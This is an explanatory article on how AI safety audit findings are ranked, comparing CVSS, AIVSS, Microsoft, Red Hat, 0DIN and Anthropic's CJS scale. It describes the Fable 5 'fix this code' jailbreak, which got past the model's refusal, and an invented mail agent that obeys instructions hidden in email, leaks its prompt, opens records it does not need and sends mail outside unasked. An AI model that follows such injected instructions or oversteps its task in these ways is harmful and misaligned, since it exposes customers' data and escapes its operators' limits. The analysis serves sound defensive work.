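# Ranking the findings of AI safety audits and evaluations by severity and exploitability

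## What an AI audit finding is and why findings are ranked

Severity ranking in AI safety means ordering the problems in an AI system so that the people responsible for it know which to deal with first. Testers find these problems in audits and evaluations by probing a model, or a product built on one, and recording what goes wrong. In the same audit, they may record that they can talk a chatbot into insults and that it occasionally writes working attack code. The people responsible can't fix everything at once, and some fixes make the product worse, so they have to choose what to fix. Security teams have had this problem with ordinary software for decades, and the current ranking methods for AI come largely from them.

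### Audits, evaluations and findings

"Audit" has a stricter meaning here than in everyday use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a report that argues for outside inspection of the leading AI companies, uses the word for both third-party evaluation of a developer's systems and practices against relevant standards, and third-party verification of the developer's safety and security claims. These activities require deep access to non-public information. An evaluation is any test of a system against some standard, and a developer can run one on its own model. For example, a company might evaluate its model by measuring how often it gives out bomb recipes. An outside team that then obtains the logs and checks the company's figure is doing part of an audit.

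Evaluators and auditors both use red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker and try to make the system fail. Much of their effort goes into jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A jailbreak is universal if it works across many different requests, and narrow if it works for only a few. The effort can be very large. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites a result that the AI developer Anthropic published in January 2026, in which over 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts produced no universal jailbreak, though testers still found narrower ones.

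A finding is one recorded weakness or unwanted behaviour, with the evidence for it. The evidence for an AI model is usually a rate, because the same prompt can succeed on one try and fail on the next. For an attack, testers report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed.

Severity is how bad the consequences are if the weakness takes effect. Likelihood is the probability that it takes effect in a stated period and setting. Exploitability is how little skill, access, money and time an attacker needs to exploit the weakness. High exploitability raises likelihood but doesn't determine it, because an easy trick may go unused for years if nobody profits from it, and some failures happen without an attacker.

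Risk combines severity with likelihood, so ranking findings by risk can reverse a ranking by severity. For example, a company's support agent might have two weaknesses. A jailbreak would expose the whole database of 100,000 customers, and the security staff estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance of that over the coming year. A separate fault could attach the wrong file to a reply and expose 500 customers, and the staff estimate a 1 in 2 chance of that. The jailbreak is 200 times as severe, but multiplying severity by likelihood gives an expected loss over the year of 100 customers' records from the jailbreak and 250 from the wrong attachment. Multiplication is only a convention, and a company that could not survive losing the whole database may sensibly fix the jailbreak first.

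### Four kinds of finding

Some findings concern a dangerous capability, meaning something harmful that a model can do if nothing stops it. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the company's Mythos 5 model as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than every other model and all but the most skilled human experts. That finding would hold even if nobody had ever misused the model.

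Other findings concern a safeguard that an attacker can bypass. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block those that look harmful. A jailbreak defeats one or both. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to CNAS.

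A behavioural tendency is something a model does in ordinary use, without an attacker, such as reading files its task does not require. Testers can report it only as a rate over trials, and the rate may change when the developer updates the model or the customer rewrites its instructions.

The last kind is a flaw in the software, permissions and tools around the model. These flaws matter most for agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps. If an agent has a password it never needs, an engineer can find that flaw by reading a configuration file, without running the model. The surrounding system also affects how much risk other findings pose. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security practitioner's newsletter Resilient Cyber, treats a jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot as an entirely different risk from the same jailbreak of a model that can act on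 a company's live infrastructure.

These kinds of finding overlap. A jailbreak is only as useful to an attacker as the capability it unlocks, and a bad tendency does little damage in an agent that lacks the permissions to act on it. Sorting findings by kind is still useful because the repairs differ. Engineers can often remove a permission in an afternoon and then confirm that it is gone. Retraining a model out of a habit takes longer, and testing afterwards shows only that the habit is less frequent, which is weaker assurance than confirming that a permission is gone. A dangerous capability may have no repair except limiting who can use the model. Most of the findings discussed below are either behavioural findings, which concern what a model tends to do, or system findings, which concern the software, permissions or tools around it.

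### What a ranking decides

Developers most often use a ranking to decide what to fix first. The order matters because fixes take engineers' time and can also make a model less useful. When Anthropic tightened a classifier to stop one jailbreak in June 2026, the new version also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. A developer that patched every minor jailbreak this way would end up with a model that refuses many legitimate requests.

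Developers also use rankings to decide whether to release a model. They ship models with known weaknesses because nobody knows how to build one without any. According to CNAS, Anthropic wrote in the documentation for its Fable 5 model that the UK AI Security Institute had built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic released the model, so it had in effect judged that these findings did not block a launch.

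Disclosure also requires deciding whom to tell, how soon, and in how much detail. Publishing a jailbreak warns defenders but also shows attackers how to use it, so these decisions depend on how severe the weakness is and how soon it can be fixed. Governments may also act on a finding. The responses CNAS sets out range from patching the jailbreak, through wider corrections to the safeguards and identity checks on users, to cutting off public access. They also include hardening the systems that attackers would be likely to target. Hayum wants the strength of the response to be based on an assessment of severity. In June 2026 the US government moved almost directly to the strongest end of that range, although the parties had not agreed on how severe the finding was.

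### The Fable 5 episode

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. It released Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work, and Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, to the general public. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) says that Amazon called administration officials on the night of Thursday 11 June with a report on how its researchers had jailbroken the new model. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

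Anthropic received the export-control directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from both models, whether they were inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Nolan (2026) reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

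On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, matches Anthropic's dates for the order, the partial approval and the lifting of the controls.

The jailbreak was very simple. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and described the jailbreak in a blog post, which Kahn (2026) summarised in *‘Fix this code’*. The researchers gave Fable 5 some code with known vulnerabilities. The model refused to review the code for security issues, but it produced patches when asked to "fix this code". The model must find a flaw before it can patch it, so an attacker could use the same request to locate flaws. According to Moussouris,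 the researchers then turned the output by hand into scripts that test the patches. Anthropic later added that in one case the model itself had produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, a detail missing from the company's statement of 12 June.

Officials treated this as serious. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest on-the-record account in a post on X on 13 June. He wrote that a highly credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had identified the jailbreak, that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. The government then issued the control "reluctantly", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. An unnamed source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness"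 at the company. Nolan relays a report from the news site Semafor that a group linked to China was suspected of having already used the jailbreak, though Semafor cautioned that the basis for the suspicion was unclear. Anthropic said that the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and objected that the government had supplied only verbal evidence. It argued that recalling models over findings of this size would halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic later tested other models and reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration. About 100 security professionals argued in an open letter, which Kahn also covered, that models like Mythos are very good at finding flaws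 but other models find them too, and that the order took a useful tool from defenders.

These tests are the best evidence of what the technique yielded, and they favour Anthropic, though the company ran them itself and had a great deal to lose. They are less relevant to what the officials may have feared. One official told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. On that view, the model behind the safeguard was what needed rating, and a small hole in the safeguard was alarming because it suggested larger ones might follow. None of the quoted officials explained this reasoning, so it is a reconstruction, but it would explain why evidence about weaker models did not settle the matter. The suspicion about China raises a separate issue, because a minor weakness that an adversary is already using may deserve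 attention before a serious one that nobody has exploited.

Moussouris had written that the weakness "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. If Anthropic is right that its new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, she was wrong on the first point. The classifier's extra false alarms support her second point. Anthropic also reported that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That judgement, as Anthropic worded it, covers the safeguards as a whole. Resilient Cyber says the Center confirmed the 99% figure, but Anthropic does not claim this in its post.

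The dispute ended without an agreed severity rating. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes a post in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". He also listed commitments the company had made on detecting and reporting risks, but he did not rate the jailbreak's severity in any of the passages that Reuters quoted. Anthropic concluded that developers have no agreed standard for deciding which findings are most urgent, and that governments have none for deciding when to act. It has since drafted a five-level scale for jailbreaks, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), but there is disagreement about who should do the rating.

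### Six findings about one agent

Auditors rarely publish enough detail for readers to rank the same findings in several ways, so this example is invented. A company runs an agent that reads its incoming mail, looks up customer records and sends replies. Testers report six findings.

| Finding | What the testers observed | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Reveals its system prompt, the standing instructions the company gave it | 90% of attempts |
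| F2 | Obeys an instruction hidden in a mail | 4% of attempts |
| F3 | Looks up customer records that the task does not need | 10% of runs |
| F4 | Writes to an outside address without asking | 20% of runs |
| F5 | A jailbreak makes it produce insults | 60% of attempts |
| F6 | A jailbreak makes it produce expert attack code | 1 attempt in 2,000 |

F5 and F6 are bypassed safeguards, and F6 also reveals a dangerous capability. F3 and F4 are behavioural tendencies. F2 is a case of prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads. It also belongs with the bypassed safeguards, but the attacker doesn't need an account and only has to send an email. F1 is the most reliable of the six and perhaps the least important. Anthropic states that getting a model to reveal its system prompt is not a cybersecurity risk, and it publishes its own. The company in the example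 should worry only if its system prompt contains a password or a confidential rule. None of the six is purely a system finding, but F3 and F4 are possible only because the software around the model lets it open any record and write to any address.

The rates for F3 and F4 are per run of normal work, with no attacker involved. If each mail is one run, an agent that handles 500 mails a day makes about 50 needless look-ups and sends mail outside unasked in about 100 runs. The other four rates are chances of success per attempt, and an attacker can try again. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries at rate *p* is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For F2, that chance passes one half at 17 mails and reaches 87% at 50. For F6, it is about 63% after 2,000 tries and 95% after 6,000. A script could send that many, unless someone watching the system notices and stops it first.

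Computer security has four ways to rank such a list. Scoring each finding by itself means answering a fixed set of questions about it and turning the answers into a number, as analysts do for software flaws with the 0 to 10 Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Ranking by evidence of exploitation puts first the weaknesses that attackers are already using or will probably use soon. Ranking chains means looking for findings that together produce a harm none produces alone, and rating the combination. For example, F2, F3 and F4 might together let a hidden instruction send customer records out of the company. Ranking by the harm at stake starts from the losses the company most needs to prevent and the decision it has to make, then moves up the findings that lead to those losses.

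## Scoring each finding by itself: CVSS and its adaptations to AI

CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws, rates each flaw on its own. Several organisations have built similar schemes for AI systems, but these differ considerably in the factors they count.

### Why security teams score findings one at a time

FIRST, a US non-profit that supports computer security incident response teams, owns CVSS. Its specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), gives security teams one method for scoring flaws across all vendors and platforms, so a company can compare a flaw in its router with one in its payroll program. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the answers behind it, so readers who disagree with the score can see which answer to dispute.

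Scoring also takes little work. A basic score requires an analyst to answer eleven questions, often from just a good description of the flaw, and one organisation can score flaws for everyone else. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) publishes basic scores for flaws in CVE, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities.

The other advantage is that defenders can score a flaw as soon as they learn of it, even if no one has exploited it. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* puts the share of catalogued flaws with known exploits at only 3 to 5 percent, so evidence of exploitation can't help defenders rank the rest. Auditors who test an AI model before release also lack such evidence, because outsiders haven't yet had a chance to attack it.

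### How CVSS 4.0 works

CVSS sorts its questions, which it calls metrics, into four groups. The Base group covers properties of a flaw that stay the same over time and from one installation to another. Five of its metrics concern exploitability and six concern impact. For impact, analysts judge confidentiality (keeping information from people who shouldn't have it), integrity (keeping data trustworthy) and availability (keeping the system working), once for the vulnerable system and once for any "subsequent system" that the attack also damages.

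| Base metric | What the analyst judges | Values, worst first |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | How close the attacker must get | Network, Adjacent, Local, Physical |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether the attacker must get round a built-in protection | Low, High |
| Attack Requirements (AT) | Whether success depends on particular conditions in the running system | None, Present |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None, Low, High |
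| User Interaction (UI) | Whether a person other than the attacker must take part | None, Passive, Active |
| VC, VI, VA | Loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability in the vulnerable system | High, Low, None |
| SC, SI, SA | The same losses in subsequent systems | High, Low, None |

The Threat group has a single metric, Exploit Maturity, which records whether attacks or working attack code already exist. In the Environmental group, the company that runs the software can replace any Base answer with one that fits its own installation, and state how much it depends on the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. The Supplemental group adds facts such as whether an attacker could automate the attack, but these never change the score.

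If nobody fills in the Threat and Environmental metrics, the formula uses their worst values. FIRST therefore wants every score labelled with the metric groups it uses, from CVSS-B for Base metrics alone to CVSS-BTE for all three groups. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) adds that a Base score measures severity, not risk.

The scores come from expert judgement. FIRST sorted about 15 million possible sets of answers, called vectors, into 270 groups of comparable severity, called MacroVectors. Experts compared vectors representing these groups, and FIRST used the comparisons to rank the groups by severity. It then spread the groups over the 0-to-10 scale, keeping the boundaries between severity bands consistent with those of the previous version.

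To score a new vector, software first finds its MacroVector and looks up that group's score in a table. The listed score belongs to the worst vector in the group, so the software subtracts a little from the score of any milder one:

score = M − (1/k) × Σ (dᵢ/Dᵢ) × (M − Mᵢ)

M is the listed score. The sum runs over five sets of related metrics, such as the three that describe impact on the vulnerable system. For each set, Mᵢ is the listed score one level down, dᵢ is the number of single steps between the new vector and the worst one in its group, and Dᵢ is the largest number of steps possible within the group. Sets already at their lowest level have no Mᵢ and drop out of the sum, and k is the number of sets that remain. The software rounds the result to one decimal place.

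FIRST gives the example of a flaw that lets an attacker take complete control of a network device. Using the abbreviations in the table above, its exploitability answers are AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:N, meaning the attacker can attack from anywhere on the internet and needs no account, special conditions or help from a user. Its impact answers are VC:H/VI:H/VA:H for the device itself, where all three losses are High, and SC:N/SI:N/SA:N for other systems, which are unaffected. In four of the five sets, this vector equals the worst in its group, so there is nothing to subtract. The fifth set, impact on subsequent systems, is at its lowest level and drops out. The score is therefore the listed 9.3, which is in the Critical band (9.0 to 10.0). High covers 7.0 to 8.9, Medium 4.0 to 6.9, and Low 0.1 to 3.9. If the attacker needed an ordinary user account first, the score would fall to 8.7.

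### OWASP's addition for agents

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published version 0.8 of its AIVSS scoring system for AI agents in March 2026. OWASP argues that an agent multiplies the damage an ordinary flaw can do. Suppose a flaw that lets an attacker slip commands into a database through a reporting tool scores 8.0. OWASP considers the outcome catastrophic if the same flaw is in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

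AIVSS starts with the CVSS score and adds an uplift, called AARS:

AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) × mitigation factor

The factor sum is the total of the agent's scores on ten properties, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. Four describe how the agent acts: without human approval, through powerful tools, on natural-language instructions, and in response to its surroundings. Two measure how much its behaviour varies for the same input and how hard its decisions are to trace. The other four are its memory across sessions, its ability to take on different identities, its interaction with other agents, and its ability to change its own instructions or code.

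The threat multiplier is 1.00 for a flaw under attack, 0.97 if working attack code or a detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if no exploit is known. OWASP makes 0.97 the default because attackers can often write an attack on an agent in plain language. The mitigation factor ranges from 1.00 for weak or absent protections to 0.67 for strong ones.

In one of OWASP's worked examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. OWASP gives this a CVSS score of 2.1, which is 7.9 points below the maximum of 10. The assistant's factors add up to 6.5, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 4.98. With no mitigation, the total is 7.08, which rounds to 7.1. The finding moves from Low to High almost entirely because of the kind of system it is in. In such cases, OWASP advises restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory before working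 on the underlying flaw.

OWASP's example also scores User Interaction incorrectly. It sets the metric to Active because the attacker has to hold a dialogue with the assistant, but FIRST's definition counts only interaction by people other than the attacker. Correcting this one value to None raises the CVSS score from 2.1 to 6.3 and the AIVSS score from 7.1 to 8.6.

More generally, AIVSS pushes scores together because it raises the lowest CVSS scores the most. OWASP's ten examples range from 2.1 to 9.4 in CVSS and cover all four bands from Low to Critical. In AIVSS they range from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven Critical and three High. OWASP tells users to treat scores within a band as equivalent, so the seven Critical examples are tied. High scores are expected because the examples are meant to show serious risks, but they give a team less help than the CVSS scores in deciding which to fix first.

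AIVSS may also do little to help rank findings about a single agent, because most of the ten factors describe the agent rather than the flaw. If two findings have the same factor sum and multipliers, the formula keeps them in their CVSS order and narrows the gap between their scores. AIVSS is more useful for comparing the same flaw in two different agents. OWASP is also drafting a companion method based on SSVC, which uses decision trees instead of scores.

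### Microsoft's and Red Hat's grades

Microsoft's *Vulnerability Severity and Content Classifications for AI Systems* grades flaws by their consequences. A prompt injection is Critical if an attacker can use it to take another user's data, or to perform privileged actions as that user, without the victim clicking anything. If the victim has to click, the injection is Important, one grade lower.

For attacks that extract information from a model, the grade depends on how sensitive the information is, even though the technique might be the same. A flaw that lets an attacker reconstruct records from the training data is graded Important if the records are confidential, Moderate if they are general, and Low if they are public. For the same three levels of sensitivity, a flaw that lets an attacker steal the model itself is graded Critical, Important and Low.

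Microsoft doesn't count extracting a system prompt as a vulnerability. It gives no reason, but the exclusion fits the rest of the tables, which mostly grade leaks by whose data gets out and how sensitive it is. A system prompt is the operator's own text and normally contains no customer data. If a developer puts a secret there, users may be able to read it, and the sensible fix is to move the secret.

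Microsoft decides whether a report about harmful content, such as hate speech, self-harm or help with weapons, is in scope for investigation, but doesn't grade its severity. It does consider how detailed the model's answer was and whether the information was available elsewhere, and both factors could help rank these reports.

Red Hat, which supplies AI models along with its business software, also has four grades. Its Critical and Important grades resemble Microsoft's grades for prompt injection. Both grades cover access to other users' data or actions on their behalf, but they differ in whether a user has to take part in the attack. The rating doesn't change if someone later publishes an exploit.

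Red Hat rates only security vulnerabilities, which it defines as weaknesses that someone can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the affected component. Red Hat calls unexpected behaviour an "AI safety" issue if it damages none of these and lies outside the model's documented purpose. It associates such issues with harmful content and doesn't classify them as vulnerabilities. This is reasonable for a team whose job is to patch software, but an auditor who adopted the same rule would have no way to rate a model that explains how to make a weapon.

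### 0DIN's score for jailbreaks

0din's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* covers some of the ground that Microsoft and Red Hat leave ungraded. 0DIN, which accepts jailbreaks for bounties, scores them from 0 to 10:

JEF = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.30 × RT + 0.30 × FD)

BV is the share of tested vendors whose models the jailbreak affects, and BM is the share of tested models it affects. RT, or retargetability, is the share of forbidden subjects on which it works. FD, or fidelity, is the average quality of the output, from 0 to 1. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak works on 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, and its output has an average quality of 0.8. The four terms come to 0.15, 0.105, 0.2 and 0.24, which add up to 0.695, so the score is 6.95.

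These weights favour breadth. 0DIN compares up to 5 vendors and 31 models, so a jailbreak that worked perfectly on one model and one subject would score only about 3.5, even if that model were the world's most capable at attacking computer systems. Breadth matters because a technique that works on every vendor's models is harder to eliminate, but the formula has no term for what the attacker can do with the output. One of 0DIN's five standard tests measures how much of a *Harry Potter* chapter a model reproduces, and another looks for instructions for weaponizing anthrax. Output of the same quality adds the same amount to the score on both tests.

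### F1 and F2 under two schemes

The six findings about the mail agent show how much scores can differ between these schemes. In F1, the agent reveals its system prompt, and in F2, it follows instructions hidden in an email. An attacker can attempt either by sending an email, without an account or help from a user. For F2, this example assumes that a hidden instruction can make the agent send out customer records. It also assumes that the records database serves only this agent, so FIRST's rules treat the agent and the database as one system.

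| Finding | Circumstances | CVSS Base score | Microsoft's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | The prompt contains nothing secret | 0.0 (None) | Not a vulnerability |
| F1 | The prompt contains an administrator's password | 8.7 (High) | Not a vulnerability |
| F2 | A hidden instruction can send out customer records | 8.2 (High) | Critical |

F2 scores half a point lower than the second version of F1 because it works in only 4% of attempts, which the analyst recorded as Attack Requirements: Present. Its score also illustrates the subtraction. The listed score for its MacroVector is 8.4, and the score one level down in the set for impact on the agent is 7.0. F2's vector is about two-fifths of the way from the higher level to the lower one, because the attack damages confidentiality but not integrity or availability. Two-fifths of the 1.4-point gap is about 0.56. Averaging over the three sets that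 have a lower level reduces this to roughly 0.2, which is subtracted from 8.4.

Both schemes rank F2 above a harmless F1. If the prompt contains a password, CVSS ranks F1 first, but Microsoft still doesn't count extracting the prompt as a flaw. However, Microsoft's ordinary security rules might well treat the stored password as a flaw.

F2's grade depends on what an attacker could make the agent do, which the testers' record doesn't settle. The testers saw the agent obey a hidden instruction but didn't record what it was. If it told the agent to end its reply with a joke, the observed harm was trivial. The High and Critical ratings are based on what the agent's permissions would let a more ambitious attacker do. FIRST tells analysts to count only an outcome they are confident an attacker can achieve, so a careful auditor would test whether an attacker could steal records before giving either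 rating. FIRST has separate guidance for flaws that attackers use in sequence.

### What the scores leave out

None of these schemes includes a success rate. FIRST says that Attack Complexity does not depend on the time or number of attempts an attacker needs. Attack Requirements comes closest, since FIRST rates it "Present" when an attack depends on conditions outside the attacker's full control and may take several tries. FIRST had software timing faults in mind, and analysts could disagree about whether a model's randomness qualifies.

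Even if it does, the metric has only two values, so F2, at 4%, would get the same value as F6, the jailbreak that produces expert attack code once in 2,000 attempts. If the developer retrained the model and cut F2's rate to 0.4%, an attacker would need about 173 mails instead of 17 for an even chance of success, but the score would stay at 8.2. The metric can also have no effect on the score. In one of FIRST's examples, a flaw with high Attack Complexity scores 7.7 whether or not Attack Requirements are present.

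OWASP writes that people assessing agents need to think in terms of probability, but its formula has no term for how often an attack succeeds. The closest factor increases as the agent's behaviour becomes more variable, so an agent that leaks data unpredictably can score higher than one that leaks it every time.

For attacks, this omission is partly defensible, because someone who can keep trying for almost nothing will probably succeed eventually. That reasoning doesn't apply to F3 and F4, the needless look-ups and the unrequested mails, because no attacker is involved. F4's rate of 20% means about 100 unrequested mails a day, and a rate of 2% would mean about 10, so the rate largely determines the harm. CVSS also can't score the finding unless the assessor invents an attacker, because every valid vector needs values for Attack Vector and Privileges Required.

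CVSS Base scores also leave out harm that involves no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. F5 makes the agent produce insults, which may embarrass the company but don't harm its systems. An analyst who followed the definitions would answer None to all six impact questions and arrive at 0.0. F6, the jailbreak that produces expert attack code, would also score 0.0, because FIRST limits the impact metrics to the direct consequences of a successful attack, and the code harms whoever the attacker targets next rather than the company's systems. F6 therefore ties with F5 and with the disclosure of a harmless system prompt, though most people would rank it far above both if it gave attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere.

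The last gap is that Base scores cannot account for deployment. Resilient Cyber points out that a jailbreak's risk depends on the system around the model, but FIRST designed the Base group to ignore local circumstances.

### The case for Environmental metrics

Defenders of CVSS can reasonably answer the complaint about deployment by pointing to the Environmental metrics, which exist for this purpose and which people skip when they rank by the Base score alone. FIRST gives the example of the 9.3 flaw in a network device. If a firewall keeps outsiders away from the device, the company changes Attack Vector from Network to Adjacent, and the score falls to 8.7. If an intrusion prevention system, which blocks known attacks, also protects the device, the company changes Attack Complexity from Low to High, and the score falls to 7.7. FIRST recommends that companies confirm that such protections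 work before they lower a score. It reports significant gains in efficiency from this but gives no measurements.

The same method works for F2. If the company lets the agent open only the record of the customer whose mail it is answering, a hidden instruction could expose very little. The analyst could then change the confidentiality loss from High to Low, which would lower the score from 8.2 to 6.3. The model would still have the flaw, but the company would have a documented reason to treat it as Medium. OWASP's agent factors serve a similar purpose less precisely, because they add a general uplift to the score, whereas an Environmental metric records a specific change.

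However, somebody has to make these adjustments for every deployment. NVD doesn't supply Environmental or Threat values, and FIRST leaves it to each company to decide when to update them. Adding a tool, widening a permission or rewriting the system prompt can make an earlier adjustment wrong. A company that runs a few agents can keep up with these changes, but a model developer can't do so for thousands of customers whose systems it has never seen.

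The Environmental metrics help less with the other two gaps. They replace answers to the existing questions, so an analyst still has nowhere to enter a rate of 4%. They do widen the range of harm by adding a Safety value for cases in which people could predictably suffer major injuries or die, but FIRST reserves it for flaws that damage the integrity or availability of the vulnerable system. The value could apply to an agent that controls a water treatment plant, but not to F6, because the jailbroken mail agent keeps working normally while it writes the attack code.

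## Scoring jailbreaks by what they add to an attacker's abilities

Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which Anthropic published as an early draft in July 2026, measures what an attacker can do with a jailbreak that they couldn't do without it. It therefore separates F5, the jailbreak that produces insults, from F6, the one that produces expert attack code, which a CVSS Base score can't do. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, published a very similar scheme. Both schemes cover only jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks.

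### How CJS works

Anthropic drafted the scale with companies in its Glasswing programme, which according to Resilient Cyber include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Anthropic wants developers and governments to have a common way to describe a jailbreak's danger, which they lacked during the dispute over Fable 5. An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes and adds up the points.

The first axis, capability gain, measures how far one successful jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available, such as vulnerability scanners and public attack software. It runs from 0 to 4, where 4 means that the model's output is as good as a domain expert's, or speeds experts up significantly, and that misuse would have severe consequences. Unreliable output lowers the score. If the model writes ten attack programs and only one works, picking it out takes the expertise that the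 jailbreak was supposed to replace.

A jailbreak that scores 0 for capability gain gets the lowest level, CJS-0, no matter how easy the technique is or how many people know it. The assessor doesn't score the other axes.

Breadth is the number of targets, tasks or types of attack on which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0 for breadth, but unlike a 0 for capability gain, this doesn't end the scoring. Anthropic gives breadth its own axis because an attacker can reuse a general technique against many targets. Many attacks also take several steps, and a broad technique is more likely to help with every step.

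The third axis, ease of weaponization, measures how much effort and skill an attacker needs to turn a technique they know into a working attack. Resilient Cyber quotes an earlier outline of the scheme, in which a jailbreak scores high if it works on the first or second try and low if it takes skilled prompting and many retries. The success rate therefore affects the score, unlike in CVSS.

Capability gain depends on whether the output would help someone who is already good at hacking, while ease of weaponization depends on whether the attacker has to be good at prompting language models. The two are easy to confuse because both involve expertise. But a jailbreak that takes a very gifted prompter might produce code that no professional could match, and a one-sentence jailbreak that anyone can paste in might produce code that every professional already has.

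Discoverability, the last axis, is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A technique gets the full score if it is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be. It gets 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work, or if a trusted reporter has kept it confidential. Techniques that ordinary red-teaming would turn up get a score in between, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*.

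An unpublished jailbreak may still be easy to find. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. An assessor who checked only whether someone had posted the exact prompt would score such jailbreaks too low. The research organisation FAR.AI measures difficulty more directly in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four models reliably.

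The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level: CJS-0 (Informational), CJS-1 (Low), CJS-2 (Medium), CJS-3 (High) or CJS-4 (Critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Mitchell reports that a publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, while a harmless demonstration of SQL injection (a standard attack on databases) is CJS-0 because it comes from common tutorials.

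### Raising the level

Assessors can raise the provisional level if they think the points understate the danger, but they can't lower it. In CVSS, a company can lower a score by recording a firewall in the Environmental metrics. At this stage of CJS, a developer can't lower the level even if its monitoring would probably catch an attacker by the twentieth attempt. The advantage of this rule is that a developer rating its own model can't argue for reducing a high score afterwards, although it still chooses the points that produce the score.

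Anthropic gives three reasons for raising a level and says there may be others. The first is that a single output is serious enough to need a response by itself, such as a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique that produced it is narrow or unreliable. AI Frontiers argues that limited jailbreaks aimed at high-risk subjects are still dangerous, but CJS would give them few points for breadth. An assessor could raise the level for this reason, but doing so is discretionary, so two assessors might well disagree.

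A level can also go up because no fix is likely soon. The last reason to raise it is that the jailbreak can be combined with other open findings to create a materially worse risk. For example, one narrow jailbreak might get a model to find flaws in a program, while another gets it to write attack code for a flaw the user describes. Someone with both can go from a target to a working attack.

Anthropic doesn't say how far a link should raise the level, or how an assessor should look for links. The zero rule may also prevent some links from counting. If scoring stops when capability gain is 0, an assessor never reaches the step that considers links, so a jailbreak that is useless alone stays at CJS-0 even if a second finding depends on it.

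### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Capability gain is measured against the tools that exist on the day of the assessment, so it can fall as tools improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a logging library used by a very large number of Java programs, which became public in December 2021. In its three examples, someone jailbreaks a model into finding the flaw, and the model does essentially the same thing each time. Two examples are set in December 2021, when by assumption nothing else can find Log4Shell, and the jailbreak is severe. The third is set today, when every scanner detects the flaw, so capability gain is 0 and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

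The Fable 5 jailbreak would probably have scored low for the same reason. If several other models could find the same vulnerabilities, as Anthropic's tests indicated, the jailbreak added little or nothing to what attackers could already do.

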